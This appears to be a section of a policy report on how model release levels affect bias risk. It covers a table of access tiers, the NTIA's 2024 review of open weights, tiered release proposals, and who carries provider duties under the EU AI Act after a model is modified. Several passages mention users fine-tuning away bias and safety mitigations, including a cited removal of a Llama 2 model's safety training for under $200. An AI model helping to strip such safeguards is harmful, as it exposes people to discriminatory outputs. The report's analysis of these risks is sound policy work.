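| Level | Access | Bias risk | Main reasons |
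|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None outside the company | Medium-high | Outsiders cannot find biases, which may spread through products built on the model |
| 1 | A published paper | Low | The paper may reveal where bias comes from |
| 2 | Query access | High | Biased answers reach a very large number of users |
| 3 | Query access with more information about the model | Medium-high | Researchers can find more, and users are fewer and more expert |
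| 4 | Download after registration | Medium | There are fewer users and more scrutiny, but old copies stay in use |
| 5 | Download by anyone | Medium | The same reasons apply |
| 6 | Everything public | Medium | Scrutiny is greatest, but the developer cannot find people who use old copies |

Greater access helps outsiders find a bias, but it makes it harder for the developer to deliver the correction to everyone. A company that hosts its model can replace it quickly. If it publishes the weights, it can release a better version, but some people will keep using the biased one.

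The ratings are the judgement of a working group of experts, supported by interviews, a survey and existing research. Some are hard to defend. For example, level 0 is rated medium-high because a company can use the model in its products. It can still do so after publishing a paper, so the low rating at level 1 seems to apply only to the paper.

The high rating for query access depends on the size of the audience. If a hosted model gives each of 100 million users one answer and 1% of the answers are biased, it produces a million biased answers. An altered model that gives 10,000 users one answer each, with 50% biased, produces 5,000. By this count the hosted model does far more harm, although each user of the altered model is far more likely to get a biased answer. However, a company can download a model once and offer it to millions of customers, which weakens Brammer's assumption that downloadable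 models have far fewer users because they are expensive to run.

A more serious limitation here is that Brammer classes bias as an "upstream" risk, one that comes from the developer's choices about data, design and training. The bias ratings therefore leave out users who deliberately alter a model. Brammer's report covers those users under malicious use, where the risk rises from low for a closed model to high for a fully open one. It cites researchers who removed the safety training of a Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. Somebody who fine-tunes a model to disparage a religion belongs in both categories, and counting such people would raise the bias ratings at levels 4 to 6. It is unclear by how much, because nobody knows how many people would use the altered models.

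The seven levels also have no obvious place for hosted fine-tuning. Level 3 assumes controls that prevent users from modifying the model, and at level 4 users can already download it. This omission makes the levels less useful for understanding how ordinary customers lose a bias mitigation.

### The arguments for open and restricted release

The US government considered the same choice a few months later. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, collected 332 public comments and published its conclusions in July 2024. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) focuses on marginal risk, meaning the additional risk from publishing the weights compared with the alternatives people would otherwise use, such as hosted models.

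In its discussion of discrimination, NTIA warns that users can deliberately fine-tune away the guardrails that reduce biased outcomes, and that companies may use the models in decisions about people's rights with little oversight. Bias does more damage in such decisions, for instance in lending, health care or criminal sentencing, than in casual conversation.

NTIA also argues that open weights make it much easier to test for bias, because universities, charities and civil rights groups can examine a model without asking the developer's permission. Local governments increasingly need such tests as they use AI in housing or education. The research described here supports this argument. Himelstein and colleagues needed the weights to steer ten models away from refusing, and Sun and colleagues needed them to trace how a model interprets the word "black".

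Open weights may also give companies more models to choose from. The opposite is what NTIA calls algorithmic monoculture, in which companies throughout an economy use one model or a few to make decisions. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three reject only 0.2³ = 0.8% of good applicants. If they use the same model in the same way, all three reject the same 20%. NTIA acknowledges that a popular open-weight model could create the same problem.

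Restricting release would make it harder to remove a mitigation, but it would also slow research on reducing bias. It would achieve less if other countries continued to publish similar models. NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at the time, but it did not rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, decide on warning signs and be ready to act. It also called for more research into whether open weights substantially change the risk of bias, and did not settle whether they enable more discrimination than they help prevent.

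The report covers only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, while the largest model altered in the experiments on installing a bias had 9 billion. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded the executive order that commissioned the report.

Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, prefer a tiered approach, in which developers would release a model more widely only after rigorously assessing its risks and giving credible evidence that they can manage them. They point out that the industry has no common standard, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Their main concern is advanced models that could help someone create a pathogen or attack computer systems.

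The proposal is an imperfect fit for bias because it sorts models by capability, and a model does not need to be advanced to discriminate. A simple loan classifier can do so on a large scale. A tier based on capability would let most of the models in these experiments through. A test for bias before release would be useful, but it would measure the developer's version and could not predict the effects of a user's fine-tuning. Developers could add a second test, in which they fine-tune the model on a few ordinary datasets and publish how its bias changes by category. Users would then know what to expect, and the test would cost little compared with training the model.

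Solaiman and colleagues argue that who can make use of released weights also depends on the cost of hardware, the ease of use and the quality of the documentation. An easy fine-tuning interface helps both a small charity adapting a model to its clients and someone trying to make the model abusive. For bias, good documentation would include fairness test results, which were missing for all twelve of the altered models that Hawkins and colleagues downloaded.

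A developer can give some people more access than others. NTIA describes arrangements in which vetted researchers receive the weights and the public does not. Outside experts could then look for hidden bias while the developer keeps control of the version most people use. This arrangement is probably the best compromise for a model that makes decisions about people, though it depends on the developer choosing researchers whose findings might embarrass it. Bias alone is a weaker reason to restrict access to a general chat model, because users can already get many biased answers with a prompt and can download similar models.

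### Who is responsible for a modified system in the EU

NTIA notes that in the United States, a company that builds a product on an open-weight model is subject to the same federal civil rights laws as one that uses a hosted model. The European Union's AI Act adds rules for AI systems themselves. Its most detailed requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Most of these duties fall on the provider, normally the company that developed the system and put it on the market. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have fewer duties.

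*Article 10* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers the data used to train and test a high-risk system. The provider's practices must address design choices, where the data came from and how the provider prepared it. The provider must also examine the data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against outsiders who try to poison the training data or design inputs that cause mistakes.

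Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, another company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A November 2026 summary, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), lists the same three cases. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

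| What happens | Who has the provider's duties |
|---|---|
| An employer uses a high-risk hiring tool as supplied | The original provider |
| The employer retrains the tool in an unplanned way that affects its compliance | The employer |
| The employer turns a general chat model into a tool for ranking applicants | The employer |
| Someone alters a downloaded chat model so that it repeats stereotypes in conversation | Usually nobody under Articles 10 and 15, because the system is not high-risk |

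The definition does not mention intent, so an employer can become the provider even if it removes a bias mitigation by accident. The original company then stops being the provider of that particular system. It must normally give the new provider the necessary information and reasonable technical access, but not if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The developer of an open-weight chat model can therefore rule out such uses in its terms and decline to help an employer that ignores those terms produce the evidence.

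The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies such a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Hawkins and colleagues' fine-tuning on Dolly took far less, since it ran on one modest graphics processor. Most people who weaken a chat model's mitigation will therefore have no duties under these rules, and the duties for high-risk systems will apply to them only if they use the model for something like hiring.

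It is also unclear how much bias a high-risk system is allowed to have. Neither article sets a maximum parity gap or bias score, so it may be hard to tell whether a rise in the gap from 0.05 to 0.20 affects compliance. Technical standards are supposed to make the requirements more precise, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). By that update, they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

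An employer that becomes a provider also needs to know the group membership of the people in its test data, which may be sensitive information such as ethnicity or religion. *Article 4a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), added by a 2026 amendment, exceptionally allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Researchers who install a bias only to study it should not need to rely on this article, because the amended Act still exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

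The same amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, an applicant who suspects that a modified model discriminated against them has to rely mainly on existing equality and data protection law.
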